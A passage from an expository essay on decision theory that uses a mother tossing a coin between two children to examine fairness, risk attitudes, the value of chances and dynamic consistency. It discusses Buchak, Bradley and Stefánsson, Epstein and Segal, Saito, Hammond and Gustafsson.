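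Filipović suggests giving up finer distinctions between outcomes and accepting that axioms such as transitivity hold only in some domains. Maurice's preferences over staying at home, Rome and mountaineering would then be intransitive but not irrational, while Herb's would be irrational because transitivity applies to choosing investments. Filipović discusses only transitivity in detail, but the idea extends naturally to independence. The mother could keep her two original outcomes, prefer the toss to both, and say that independence doesn't apply to dividing things between children.

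This avoids the impossible options and empty cells that tags create. But someone still has to say where each domain ends, and deciding which choices are like Herb's looks very similar to deciding which differences are like Maurice's. The mother also loses her tags' guidance on how much risk to accept for a fair toss. Without independence she needs another rule, and she should choose it carefully, because the rule that multiplies the two children's expected utilities gives every direct gift a score of 0. Under that rule she would fetch the coin even if the dog were 99 per cent certain to get there first.

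### Is caution an attitude to outcomes?

Fairness and excitement can at least be described as part of an outcome, but Buchak argues that caution about risk is different. Her theory separates a person's attitude to risk from their utilities, so a cautious person can dislike how a gamble's possible results are spread without valuing any result differently.

To calculate the value of a gamble in this theory, start with the utility of its worst result. Then take each better result in turn and add the improvement over the one before, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the total is just expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious agent, Rhoda, has r(p) = p². She values a fair coin toss for a utility of 100 or 0 at

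0 + (½)² × 100 = 25,

where an expected-utility maximiser would value it at 50.

Rhoda can make Allais's choices without any redescription. Suppose her utilities are 0 for winning nothing, 1 for 1 million and 2 for 5 million. The near-sure gamble gives her a 99 per cent chance of at least 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million. Squaring these probabilities, she values it at 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so she takes the sure million, which is worth 1. The 11 per cent ticket is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the 10 per cent ticket is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she takes the 10 per cent ticket.

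The theory does not accommodate the mother's preference for the toss, however. If the treat is worth 1 whichever child gets it, Rhoda values the toss at 1 + (½)² × (1 − 1) = 1, the same as a direct gift. No attitude to risk can change this, because r(p) is never more than 1, so no gamble can be worth more than its best result. A mother who accepts Buchak's theory would still need a tag for fairness to prefer the toss.

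Pettigrew thinks that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory permits. He wants to keep the older theory because he regards the value a person assigns to an option as an estimate of the utility it will yield, and he argues that expected utilities are better estimates. Buchak illustrates this with a bet on heads that pays 100 or 0, the opposite bet on tails, and the option of not betting, which is worth 50 however the coin lands. An expected-utility maximiser estimates all three at 50. Rhoda estimates each bet at 25. If the coin lands heads, the maximiser's squared errors add up to 50² + 50² = 5000, and Rhoda's to 75² + 25² = 6250. The totals are the same if it lands tails, so Rhoda's estimates are worse either way.

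Buchak replies that this doesn't show that Rhoda will ever choose an option that turns out worse however the coin lands. The argument also depends on squaring the errors. If we add them without squaring, the total is 100 for both agents.

### Putting caution into the outcomes

Buchak's objection to redescribing Rhoda's preferences was a dilemma. If the new utilities are unconstrained, they can fit almost any preferences and any probabilities, as in the triviality proof. If they are constrained enough to prevent this, she thought, they become inconsistent.

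In a gamble with four prizes, the natural redescription multiplies each prize's utility by the weight Rhoda gives that prize, divided by the prize's probability. Prize 1 has probability 0.3 and receives a weight of 1² − 0.7² = 0.51, so its utility is multiplied by 0.51/0.3 = 1.7. But prizes 2 and 3 are equally good, and their new utilities depend on which one we happen to list first.

| | Prize 1 | Prize 2 | Prize 3 | Prize 4 |
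|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Utility if certain | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| New utility, listing prize 2 before prize 3 | 5.1 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| New utility, listing prize 3 before prize 2 | 5.1 | 5 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| New utility, treating prizes 2 and 3 together | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

All three sets of new utilities give the gamble an expected utility of 4.14, which is what Rhoda thinks it is worth. The last row shows Pettigrew's solution, which combines all prizes with the same original utility before working out their weight, so how we list them no longer matters. Buchak accepts that this answers her charge of inconsistency.

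Her remaining complaint is that the new utilities make little sense. Prize 1 has a utility of 5.1 when it comes from the gamble, while prize 4, which is better, has a utility of only 2.4. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* defends this kind of result. A cautious person who receives the lowest prize knows that the gamble guaranteed at least that much and gave her a chance of more, so she values it more than the same prize received for certain. If she receives the highest prize, she knows she was lucky to get it, so she values it less.

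But the zero point is still arbitrary. If we subtract 5 from all the original utilities, prize 1 is worth −2 if certain and −3.4 if it comes from the gamble, so Rhoda now seems to value it less because it came from a gamble. Buchak concludes that the new utility is a "muddle" of how much Rhoda values a prize and how she feels about risk.

Buchak also holds that decision theory should represent people as choosing means to their ends. The options are the means and the outcomes are the ends, so utilities should attach only to outcomes. A utility for "prize 4, from this gamble" mixes the two. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* replies that people often do care about means, and borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone must either kill one prisoner or let a firing squad shoot twelve, including that one. It isn't irrational for them to think the prisoner's death worse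 if they cause it themselves. They can start with the utility of the death when somebody else causes it and adjust this for their own part in it. The post argues that Rhoda similarly starts with the utility of a prize received for certain and adjusts it for the risk.

Williams's example supports the mother's case better than it supports this account of Rhoda. One can mind who killed the prisoner, just as the mother can mind how Ben came by the treat. But Rhoda has won the best prize available, and learning that she was lucky to get it gives her no obvious reason to think less of it.

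## Is it the chance itself that has value?

The mother tosses her coin whichever option she takes, so "a coin was tossed" is true even when she hands the treat straight to Ben. The tag "after a fair toss" must therefore mean more than that. It could refer to a past event (the toss decided who got the treat), a chance (the losing child had a one in two chance of winning), or a counterfactual (the loser would have won if the coin had landed the other way). With a fair coin all three are true together, so it didn't matter in the earlier tables which one the extra 0.1 was for, but with a loaded coin some can be true without the others.

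### A coin that nearly always lands heads

Suppose the coin lands heads with probability p, and Abbie gets the treat on heads. If the mother values the past event, each result is worth 1.1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.999 therefore leaves the bonus unchanged, although Ben then has almost no chance of the treat. Raising p from 0.999 to 1 removes the whole bonus.

The problem gets worse if she slightly favours one child. Suppose Abbie getting the treat is worth 0.02 more than Ben getting it, with or without a toss. A coin that gives Abbie the treat with probability p is then worth 1.1 + 0.02p. Any such coin beats giving the treat straight to Abbie, which is worth only 1.02. But however biased a coin she picks, one more biased towards Abbie would be better, so she has no best option.

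If she values the loser's chance, the bonus should grow with that chance. Let it be 0.2 times the probability that the loser had of winning. When Abbie wins, Ben had a chance of 1 − p, so the result is worth 1 + 0.2(1 − p). When Ben wins, Abbie had a chance of p, so the result is worth 1 + 0.2p. The average is

V(p) = p[1 + 0.2(1 − p)] + (1 − p)[1 + 0.2p] = 1 + 0.4p(1 − p).

| Probability that Abbie wins | Fixed bonus for any toss | V(p) = 1 + 0.4p(1 − p) |
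|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 51% | 1.1 | 1.09996 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.075 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 1.0004 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The bonus now peaks at a fair coin and fades smoothly to nothing, and a bias that nobody would notice costs almost nothing.

The drawback is that an outcome's utility now depends on its probability. "Abbie gets the treat" is worth 1.1 as the result of a fair toss and 1.0002 as the result of a 99.9 per cent coin. Over the two original outcomes, V is quadratic in p, whereas an expected utility is always linear in p. The mother can turn V back into an expected utility by writing the chance into the outcome, as in "Abbie gets it, and Ben had a chance of one half". But independence then rarely applies, because mixing lotteries changes the outcomes themselves. If she mixes a fair toss half and half with a direct gift to Abbie, Abbie's chance rises to 75 per cent, which changes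 the chance written into each outcome. The triviality proof used the same device. The mother avoids triviality because a single number, 0.2, fixes her utilities for every coin, so anyone who knows that she values a fair toss at 1.1 can predict that she values a 75 per cent coin at 1.075.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that the chance of a good has diminishing marginal value, so that a 50% chance is worth more than half as much as the good itself. For example, a chance of x might be worth x + 0.2x(1 − x) to each child. A 50% chance is then worth 0.55, so a fair coin gives the two children a total of 1.1, and for any coin their values add up to V(p). By "chance" they mean an objective probability, not anyone's degree of belief, so a secretly loaded coin is less valuable even if nobody finds out. They leave open whether to write the chances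 into the outcomes or to give up State Dominance, which compares options only by their outcomes.

Valuing chances doesn't explain everything parents want from a coin, though. V depends only on p, so asking the dotty kindergarten teacher, who is equally likely to name either child, also scores 1.1. A mother who would refuse to ask the teacher wants something besides equal chances.

### Where the quadratic comes from

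The formula may look like a convenient invention, but there is an argument for its shape. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, start from Harsanyi's theorem that a society should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. They keep his assumption that each member maximises expected utility. They also require that society prefer one option to another if nobody likes it less and somebody likes it more, and that its preferences be continuous. They then replace society's independence axiom with two other conditions, which apply whenever society is indifferent between two lotteries P and Q:

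- Randomisation preference: if one member prefers P and another prefers Q, an even mixture of the two is better than either.
- Mixture symmetry: a mixture with a share α of P and 1 − α of Q is exactly as good as one with the shares exchanged.

Randomisation preference states Diamond's intuition as an axiom. It contradicts independence, which implies that the even mixture is no better than P or Q. Mixture symmetry follows from independence but is much weaker. The argument for mixture symmetry is that when society is indifferent between P and Q, it judges that the competing claims balance, and preferring a two-thirds chance for Abbie to a two-thirds chance for Ben would contradict that judgement.

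Epstein and Segal prove that preferences satisfy all these conditions if and only if some quadratic function of the members' expected utilities represents them, where the function rises with each person's utility and favours mixtures. It is easy to see why a quadratic function W respects mixture symmetry. Write U(P) for the list of everyone's expected utilities under P. For any quadratic W,

W(αU(P) + (1 − α)U(Q)) − W((1 − α)U(P) + αU(Q)) = (2α − 1)[W(U(P)) − W(U(Q))],

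and the right side is zero when P and Q are equally good. The converse is the hard part, and it rests on Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, who had introduced the axiom as a weakening of independence.

The mother's formula belongs to this family. If a and b are the children's expected utilities, with the treat worth 1 to each, let

W = a + b + 0.4ab.

Setting a = p and b = 1 − p gives V(p). This function also avoids the main fault of multiplying a and b, which gave every direct gift a value of 0. If fetching the coin gives the dog a chance q of eating the treat, each child's expected utility is (1 − q)/2, and the toss is worth (1 − q) + 0.1(1 − q)². That exceeds 1 only if q is below about 8.4 per cent. The limit is a little lower than the 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent, found with the fixed tag, because the dog reduces the children's chances as well as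 the likelihood that anyone gets the treat.

The theorem doesn't determine the number 0.4. As we choose numbers closer to zero, we approach Harsanyi's plain sum, and how large the number should be is an ethical question. The symmetry argument is also limited to two lotteries. Suppose we mix three equally good lotteries, then exchange the shares of two of them while leaving the third alone. Epstein and Segal deny that we must be indifferent to this exchange. If we had to be, we could let the third lottery be a copy of the second, and it would follow that every mixture of the first two is equally good and tossing a coin is worthless. They argue that the third lottery upsets the balance between the other two, which is plainly right when it duplicates one of them.

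### What would have happened on tails

The counterfactual reading of the tag has the most developed theory. Jeffrey's decision theory ranks propositions, but it lacks propositions such as "Ben would have got the treat if the coin had landed tails". Jeffrey tried to add them and gave up, saying "I expect it's unsolvable". In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson add them as follows.

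The theory starts with possible worlds, each of which is a complete way for things to be. For each supposition, such as "the coin lands tails", it adds the world that would be actual if the supposition were true. Its basic unit is a list containing the actual world and the world added for each supposition. "Ben gets the treat" is the set of all lists whose first entry is a world where he gets it. "Ben would get the treat on tails" is the set of all lists whose entry for tails is a world where he gets it.

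The agent assigns a probability and a utility to each list. The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of its lists, weighted by their probabilities. These sets of lists combine with "and", "or" and "not" as ordinary propositions do, so Bolker's axioms and theorem apply to them unchanged.

An option is now a conjunction of conditionals. Giving the treat to Abbie means that she would get it on heads and would get it on tails. Letting the coin decide means that she would get it on heads and Ben would get it on tails. For the mother, the utilities could be these:

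| | Abbie would have got it on the other side | Ben would have got it on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Abbie gets it | 1 | 1.1 |
| Ben gets it | 1.1 | 1 |

A direct gift leads to one of the cells worth 1 however the coin lands, and the toss leads to one of the cells worth 1.1. The toss therefore has a desirability of ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 1.1 = 1.1, and Diamond's preference is consistent with Bolker's axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson think it isn't enough to label one outcome "fair" and the other "unfair", because the label doesn't explain what makes a lottery's results fair. Here, the relation between what happened and what would have happened explains it.

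The same device handles the Allais paradox. If winning nothing is worse when the other choice would have guaranteed a prize, then it is worse in the near-sure gamble than with the 10 per cent ticket, and both of the common choices can maximise desirability. The usual redescriptions treat the two examples as unrelated, adding regret to one and fairness to the other. On this theory, both examples involve preferences about how the actual result compares with one that didn't occur.

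The theory gives up an assumption that Bradley and Stefánsson call *ethical actualism*, that the value of what happens never depends on what merely could have happened. Expected utility theory needs both this assumption and independence. They are different conditions, though economists and philosophers have often treated the first as the reason for accepting the second. Suppose someone knows that the coin landed heads and still wants it to be true that Ben would have got the treat on tails. If she wants this just as much whoever got the treat on heads, she values each side of the coin separately, as independence requires, but she violates ethical actualism because she cares about something that never happened.

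Expected utility, as they define it in this framework, also restricts beliefs. What would happen under one supposition must be probabilistically independent of what would happen under any supposition incompatible with it. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, so that opening either one gives a one-half chance of winning. Independence would then imply a probability of one quarter that opening the left box would win and opening the right box would also win, which is impossible with only one prize.

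This example seems less damaging to expected utility theory than Bradley and Stefánsson suggest. A follower of Savage would avoid the difficulty by using "the prize is on the left" and "the prize is on the right" as the states, rather than the opening of one box or the other. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that decision theorists already restrict Savage's theory to states that are independent of the agent's acts. The fair toss is better evidence for their view, because the dependence there is between values and no choice of states removes it.

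The loaded coin is a problem for the counterfactual reading too. The table above doesn't include probabilities, so a 99.9 per cent coin leads to the cells worth 1.1 just as a fair one does. Even a coin with heads on both sides leads to them, provided that the mother would have given Ben the treat on tails. In this simple form, the counterfactual does no better on the test than the past event did. The framework allows a repair, because utilities attach to whole worlds and a world can include the coin's bias. The mother could value "Ben would have got it on tails" at 0.2 times the chance of tails. But then the counterfactual's value depends on the chance, as it does in V(p).

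### Is the unfairness part of the result?

Broome keeps ethical actualism and still allows the mother to toss. He asks how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does, and he treats unfairness as a harm in the result. If the mother gives Abbie the treat without a toss, Ben goes without a treat and also suffers an unfairness. If he loses a fair toss, he only goes without the treat. What would have happened on tails explains why he was or wasn't treated unfairly, but the unfairness is a harm that actually happened to him. It can't just be a feeling, since Ben may never learn how his mother decided.

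In Diamond's case, Broome's view and the counterfactual theory lead to the same choice, and it is hard to imagine an observation that could decide between them. But Broome has to explain which treatment is unfair, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson can simply place the value in the relation between what happened and what could have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson admit that they still haven't explained why that relation should matter morally.

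In his 1975 reply to Diamond and Sen, Harsanyi rejected the idea that lotteries promote fairness. According to Epstein and Segal, he also argued that an artificial lottery would be unnecessary even if chances did have value, because accidents of birth and life history have already given everyone a chance. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

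One of Harsanyi's examples concerns genes, which affect people's talents and health. He thought that if chances are valuable, we ought to welcome a programme that reshuffled genes at random, and hardly anyone would. Epstein and Segal reply that randomisation preference calls for a lottery only when society is indifferent between the people it would affect. Before anyone is born, society may well be indifferent about who gets which genes, but genes are already assigned at random at that stage. Afterwards people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, and a second draw would make things worse. Following Sen, they add that the example is a problem for Harsanyi's own theory, because a society that maximises the sum of utilities would be indifferent to the reshuffle.

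They make the same point with organ transplants, which they imagine to be free and entirely safe. When someone's kidney fails, the state could do nothing, or it could draw lots and force the loser to swap kidneys with the patient. One person ends up with a bad kidney either way, so the sum of utilities is the same and Harsanyi's society is indifferent. On Epstein and Segal's theory, the kidney failure already counts as a lottery, and the forced swap is strictly worse.

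These replies work, but they depend on when we start counting chances. Epstein and Segal discuss a society that must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. A rule that always drafts the green-eyed person looks unfair, yet before birth each had the same chance of green eyes. Their axioms require some randomisation, but they acknowledge that the axioms don't determine whether nature's randomisation is enough. The mother could likewise adopt a rule that single treats go to the elder child, because either might have been the elder. Few parents would regard this as a substitute for tossing a coin, and neither would the younger child. So anyone who values chances also has to specify when they start to count, and no theorem determines this.

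Other reasons for drawing lots don't depend on chances having value. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly because it guards against partiality and oppression. The second reason applies only where someone might abuse the power to choose. It gives the mother no reason to toss a coin if she trusts herself completely, but it explains why she might distrust the teacher.

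### Valuing both chances and results

Suppose the mother can also bet on the coin, so that both children get a treat on heads and neither does on tails. Each child has a one-half chance, as when the coin decides who gets a single treat, so W = a + b + 0.4ab is 1.1 for both options. Yet many people would see a difference, because after the bet neither child has to watch the other eat. Someone who judges ex ante will be indifferent, while someone who judges ex post and dislikes unequal results will prefer the bet.

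Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, interprets a linearity condition on social choices as requiring the same choice whether we assess welfare before or after the uncertainty is resolved. He proves that the only rules which satisfy this condition and never waste a chance to make everyone better off are utilitarian ones, which maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. A society that cares about equality therefore has to choose when to assess welfare.

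Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, study a person who divides money between herself and someone else. She might like (8, 5), meaning 8 for her and 5 for him, at least as well as the more equal (7, 7). But if a coin is tossed and heads gives her 1000 and him nothing, she may strictly prefer (7, 7) to (8, 5) on tails, because he does so badly on heads. This preference is a very weak form of ex ante fairness, yet it violates independence, even if we require independence only for fair coins. It therefore also conflicts with prospect theory, a leading descriptive rival of expected utility theory, in the versions that leave a probability of one half undistorted.

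Their second result concerns ex post fairness, and it does not mention independence. They prove that no transitive preferences can satisfy all of the following:

- Ex post fairness: for some amounts, she prefers a coin toss in which the two of them do well or badly together to one in which their fates are opposite.
- Correlation invariance: if she prefers one gamble over her own money to another while his winnings stay fixed, she still prefers it when his winnings on heads and tails change places.
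- State independence: it doesn't matter to her which result comes with heads and which with tails.

To see why, suppose he gets nothing on heads and 1 on tails. By ex post fairness, she would rather get her own 1 on tails, when he also gets 1, than on heads. Now suppose his winnings are swapped, so that he gets 1 on heads and nothing on tails. By correlation invariance, she should still prefer to get her 1 on tails, but this now means that she prefers unequal results to equal ones. Since she doesn't care which side of the coin is which, this contradicts her first preference. A person who minds unequal results therefore can't decide which risks to take with her own money without considering how they are correlated with other people's.

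It is still possible to care about both kinds of fairness. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post measure does so, at the cost of independence and correlation invariance. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, gives such an average a foundation in axioms. He values a lottery p at

V(p) = δU(E[x]) + (1 − δ)E[U(x)],

where x lists everyone's payoffs and E is the average over the lottery. The first term applies U to the expected payoffs and so measures equality of chances. The second averages U over the actual results. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, says how much chances count. For U he takes a standard model by Fehr and Schmidt, in which a person gets her own payoff, minus α for each unit by which someone else has more than she does (envy) and minus β for each unit by which someone has less (guilt).

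Saito's central axiom is dominance, which requires that a lottery be at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good both in its expected payoffs and in its results. He keeps independence only for mixtures with an equal division, since these can't change who is ahead of whom. Together with axioms that yield Fehr and Schmidt's model when nothing is uncertain, these two conditions are equivalent to his formula. For anyone who feels any envy or guilt, the preferences determine a unique δ.

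His example is a man who finds a ticket to the Super Bowl and wonders whether to keep it or toss a coin for it with his brother. Let the ticket be worth 1, with α = 1 and β = 0.6. Keeping it gives him 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Judged by chances, the toss is worth ½, because the brothers' expected payoffs are equal. Judged by results, it is worth ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−1) = −0.3, because he feels guilty if he wins and envious if he loses. So he tosses the coin only if

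0.5δ − 0.3(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4,

which means that δ must be at least 0.875. Chances have to count seven times as much as results before he will risk the ticket, and if β were below one half he would keep it whatever the value of δ. The mother's case is much easier. She doesn't want the treat herself, and one child will go without it whatever she does, so if she minds the inequality equally either way, results give her no reason for or against the toss. Any positive weight on chances is then enough to make her prefer it.

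## Will the agent abide by the coin once it has landed?

So far the mother has only had to decide whether to toss the coin. After it lands, she still has the treat and has to decide whether to give it to the winner.

Suppose the treat is an ice cream that melts a little during each toss, losing 0.01 of its value. The mother values a coming toss at 1.1 and handing over the ice cream at 1, and she ignores tosses that have already happened. The coin lands tails, so Ben should get the ice cream. But she now faces the same choice as before the toss. Handing it over is worth 1 and tossing again is worth 1.1 − 0.01 = 1.09, so she tosses again. She does the same after every toss, so she never hands over the ice cream. After ten tosses she has lost 0.1, which is all she stood to gain from tossing.

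Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is time for only five tosses before bed. She can foresee that she will use all five, whatever she intends now. Tossing five times is still worth 1.1 − 0.05 = 1.05, which is more than 1, so she starts. She loses 0.05 to get a fair result, when a single toss would have given her one for a loss of 0.01.

A procedure tag stops her after one toss, because "Ben gets it after a fair toss" is already worth 1.1.

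| After the coin has landed | Past tosses ignored | Outcome records the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand the ice cream to the winner | 1 | 1.1 |
| Toss again | 1.09 | 1.09 |

(The tag still means that the toss decided who got the ice cream, so giving it to Abbie after tails would be worth only 1.)

If tossing carried no penalty, both options in the right-hand column would be worth 1.1, and she would have no reason to stop. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a second toss would be unfair. If Ben wins and she tosses again, Abbie's overall chance was three quarters, with one half from the first toss and one quarter from the second. By the earlier formula for valuing chances, this is worth 1 + 0.4 × ¾ × ¼ = 1.075, less than a single fair toss. But the calculation assumes that she would have accepted the result if Abbie had won. If she would have tossed again either way, each child still had a chance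 of one half. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention a possible reason to stop that doesn't depend on this assumption, which is that once Ben has won, the ice cream is his and Abbie no longer has a claim to it.

### The argument from changed plans

The mother's endless tossing illustrates a general argument for independence, whose best-known version the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, it relies on two assumptions about choices that unfold over time:

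- Consequentialism: what an agent chooses at any moment depends only on what can still happen.
- Reduction: an agent ranks plans in the same way as one-off options that would have the same results.

Suppose someone prefers option f to option g if it rains, and also if it doesn't, but prefers g when she doesn't know the weather. By Reduction, she prefers the plan of taking g whatever the weather. By Consequentialism, she takes f once she knows the weather, so she doesn't carry out her plan. An agent who accepts both assumptions and always carries out her plans therefore can't have such preferences.

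The mother with two equal children doesn't quite fit this argument. After tails she is indifferent between giving the treat to Ben and giving it to Abbie, so she can follow the coin without breaking either assumption. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore add a third person. The decision-maker can give the good to R, or toss a coin between B and G at a small cost to whoever wins. Say that the cost is 0.05 and the fairness of a toss is worth 0.1. The toss is then worth 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05, and giving the good to R is worth 1. But after the coin has landed, giving it to the winner yields only 0.95 if the toss no longer counts, so she gives it to R. (R has no chance of winning the toss, which makes this an odd example of fairness, but the argument needs someone who would benefit more than either possible winner.)

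If she foresees this, she won't bother to toss the coin. She would pay a neighbour 0.02 to hand out the good according to the toss, since 1.03 is more than 1, but she would get the full 1.05 if she followed the result herself.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) treats such payments as the most promising evidence that violating independence is irrational. They can leave an agent worse off whatever happens. One example is Rhoda, the cautious agent from Buchak's theory, who weights a probability p by p². Suppose someone draws a ball for Allais's first choice, but at first tells her only whether it is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets a million. If it is, she can take a million or a 10 in 11 chance of winning 5 million.

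Before the draw, Rhoda prefers to plan on taking the million, because the sure million is worth 1 to her and the near-sure gamble is worth 0.9901. But if the ball is one of the first eleven, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and she will take it. She foresees this and pays 0.005 for a contract that commits her to the million. Whichever ball is drawn, she ends up with 0.995, although she could have had 1 by taking the million without a contract.

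### Risks that someone has already borne

Machina rejects Consequentialism. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* quotes his remark that, for an agent who violates independence, a risk that didn't materialise is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant. After the coin lands tails, the mother can no longer give Abbie a chance at the treat by tossing it. But Abbie had that chance and lost, and this still affects the value of giving the treat to Ben.

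The mother can therefore keep her original preference between whole lotteries and apply it after the toss. She compares the complete plan "Abbie on heads, Ben on tails" with "Abbie on heads, Abbie on tails", even though the coin has landed tails. The first is worth 1.1 and the second 1, so she gives the treat to Ben. She doesn't have to change her outcomes, but their values are non-separable, which means the value of what happens on tails depends on what would have happened on heads.

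Bradley and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion from their view that chances have value in themselves. B and G benefited from having a chance before the coin landed, but they had that chance only if the decision-maker was really going to follow the coin. Giving the good to R afterwards would therefore destroy the benefit, even though it lies in the past. So she has a reason to follow the coin even after it lands, and she can foresee that she will.

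Bradley and Stefánsson don't extend this defence to the Allais paradox. Once Rhoda knows that the ball is one of the first eleven, she can still avoid all risk by taking the million, whatever prize the other 89 balls would have paid. They therefore think that someone who wants to avoid risk or regret should take the million in both of Allais's choices if she learns this before choosing. She may still prefer the 10 per cent ticket to the 11 per cent ticket if she has to choose before the draw. Together, these preferences violate Reduction, because she ranks the same pattern of prizes differently depending on when she learns about the ball.

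This seems right, so Machina's remark fits fairness better than caution. Whether Ben won the treat fairly depends on what happened before he got it, but someone afraid of ending up with nothing has no obvious reason to care about a danger that has passed.

Valuing chances also makes the mother want to avoid some information. She has to decide which child gets heads before she sees how the coin landed. If she has already seen it land heads, choosing "heads for Abbie" amounts to choosing Abbie. Economists sometimes treat a preference for not knowing as a sign of irrationality, since information is normally useful. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this preference follows from wanting to give people a chance, so it can't count as a separate objection.

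### Is it rational to keep to the plan?

The 2026 LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* makes a broader case against the axiom. It mainly argues that Hammond's premises are sufficient for independence, but an agent can avoid exploitation without satisfying all of them. An agent who always carries out the plan she preferred at the start can't be talked into paying to change it halfway through. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. The alternative is *sophisticated choice*, in which the agent predicts what she will do later and plans around it.

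The post originally claimed that sophisticated choice also protects against exploitation, but its author corrected this after Elliott Thornley objected in the comments. Thornley argued that an agent is exploited whenever she pays for something she could have kept for free, even if she knew what choices were coming. Rhoda's contract is a good example, because she foresees everything and still pays 0.005 for nothing.

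Thornley also raised an objection to resolute choice, crediting it to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. When the time comes to carry out the plan, the agent either acts against her current preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them to fit the plan, which doesn't defend the original ones. The author replied that the agent's preference was about the whole course of events from the beginning, so it never changes.

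This reply works well for the mother, who wants the result of a fair toss both before and after the coin lands. It is less convincing for the post's example, an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. As another commenter pointed out, agents who satisfy independence carry out their plans too. The author would have to show a case in which the investor follows her plan even though she would choose differently if she considered her remaining options afresh, and the post doesn't give one.

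The post connects this issue with a comment by Scott Garrabrant, who thinks the usual arguments for expected utility contain a hidden assumption that after observing something, an agent stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently. The mother violates this assumption if she gives the treat to Ben because Abbie would have got it on heads. Garrabrant takes the *updateless* agents studied on LessWrong as evidence that rationality doesn't require the assumption. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy from the point of view she had before observing anything.

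*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that the charge of irrationality fails whichever way we understand an agent's ends. If her ends include facing some lotteries rather than others, we can't criticise her for pursuing them, even if they lead her to change her plans. If her ends are only outcomes, Rhoda's payment of 0.005 is a mistake. But then she need not follow her preferences between lotteries, since neither the million nor the gamble is clearly the better means to her ends. She can therefore avoid the loss without adopting independence, by declining the contract and then taking the million, even though she would rather gamble at that point.

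Counting lotteries among a person's ends has a drawback, however. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and could add a free extra piece if the friend on the left wins. She might refuse because it would make their prospects unequal, even though the offer would do some good if that friend wins and no harm if the other does. If her attitudes to lotteries are beyond criticism, we can't call her refusal irrational. The mother's formula from the previous section, a + b + 0.4ab, would make her accept, since it rises with each child's expected utility. But that is an ethical assumption about valuing chances, which the defence of resolute choice doesn't require.

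### When keeping to the plan hurts the loser

Following the coin is easy to defend when one child must lose out no matter what the mother does, but harder when the loser could still be helped after the toss. Gustafsson (2021) describes such a case in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Its ex ante version works out each person's expected well-being, applies a function that gives extra weight to low levels, and adds up the results.

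Gustafsson's argument works for any such function, so we can use the square root as an example. After a coin lands, we can either give Alice and Bob a well-being of 1 each or choose an unequal division. The unequal division gives Alice 1.6 and Bob 0.5 on heads, and the reverse on tails.

| | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide equally on heads and tails | 1 | 1 | √1 + √1 = 2 |
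| Divide unequally on heads and tails | 1.05 | 1.05 | √1.05 + √1.05 ≈ 2.05 |

Before the toss, the unequal plan is better for both of them. But after the coin has landed, the unequal division is worth only √1.6 + √0.5, or about 1.97, so the theory recommends equality whether the coin landed heads or tails. Anyone who follows the theory step by step therefore gives both people a lower expectation than the unequal plan would have. The ex ante version was supposed to be better than the ex post one because it avoided this.

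Resolute prioritarians could judge every choice by the expectations people had before the toss. Gustafsson replies that there is no good reason to privilege that moment, since we could always choose an earlier one. He considers using the moment of each agent's first choice. But if Alice makes the choice on heads and Bob on tails, and neither has made one before, each first chooses after the coin has landed, so both divide equally and the problem returns. Using the beginning of time would give everyone the same starting point, but many people might never have existed, and it isn't clear that someone has any level of well-being in a history without them. Harsanyi's lottery of birth raised a similar difficulty for valuing chances.

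He also objects that the resolute version abandons the idea behind prioritarianism. On heads, it requires us to raise Alice from 1 to 1.6 and leave Bob at 0.5, although we know who will gain and who will lose. Bob's earlier chance of getting 1.6 may be some compensation, but it doesn't make him better off now.

The mother would face the same problem if she found a knife after the toss and could cut the treat in half. Ben won fairly, but his sister wouldn't have to go without. A tag worth 0.1 gives the mother some reason to let him keep the whole treat, but someone who cares strongly about equal results might reasonably think it isn't enough.

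### Can the two repairs lead to different choices?

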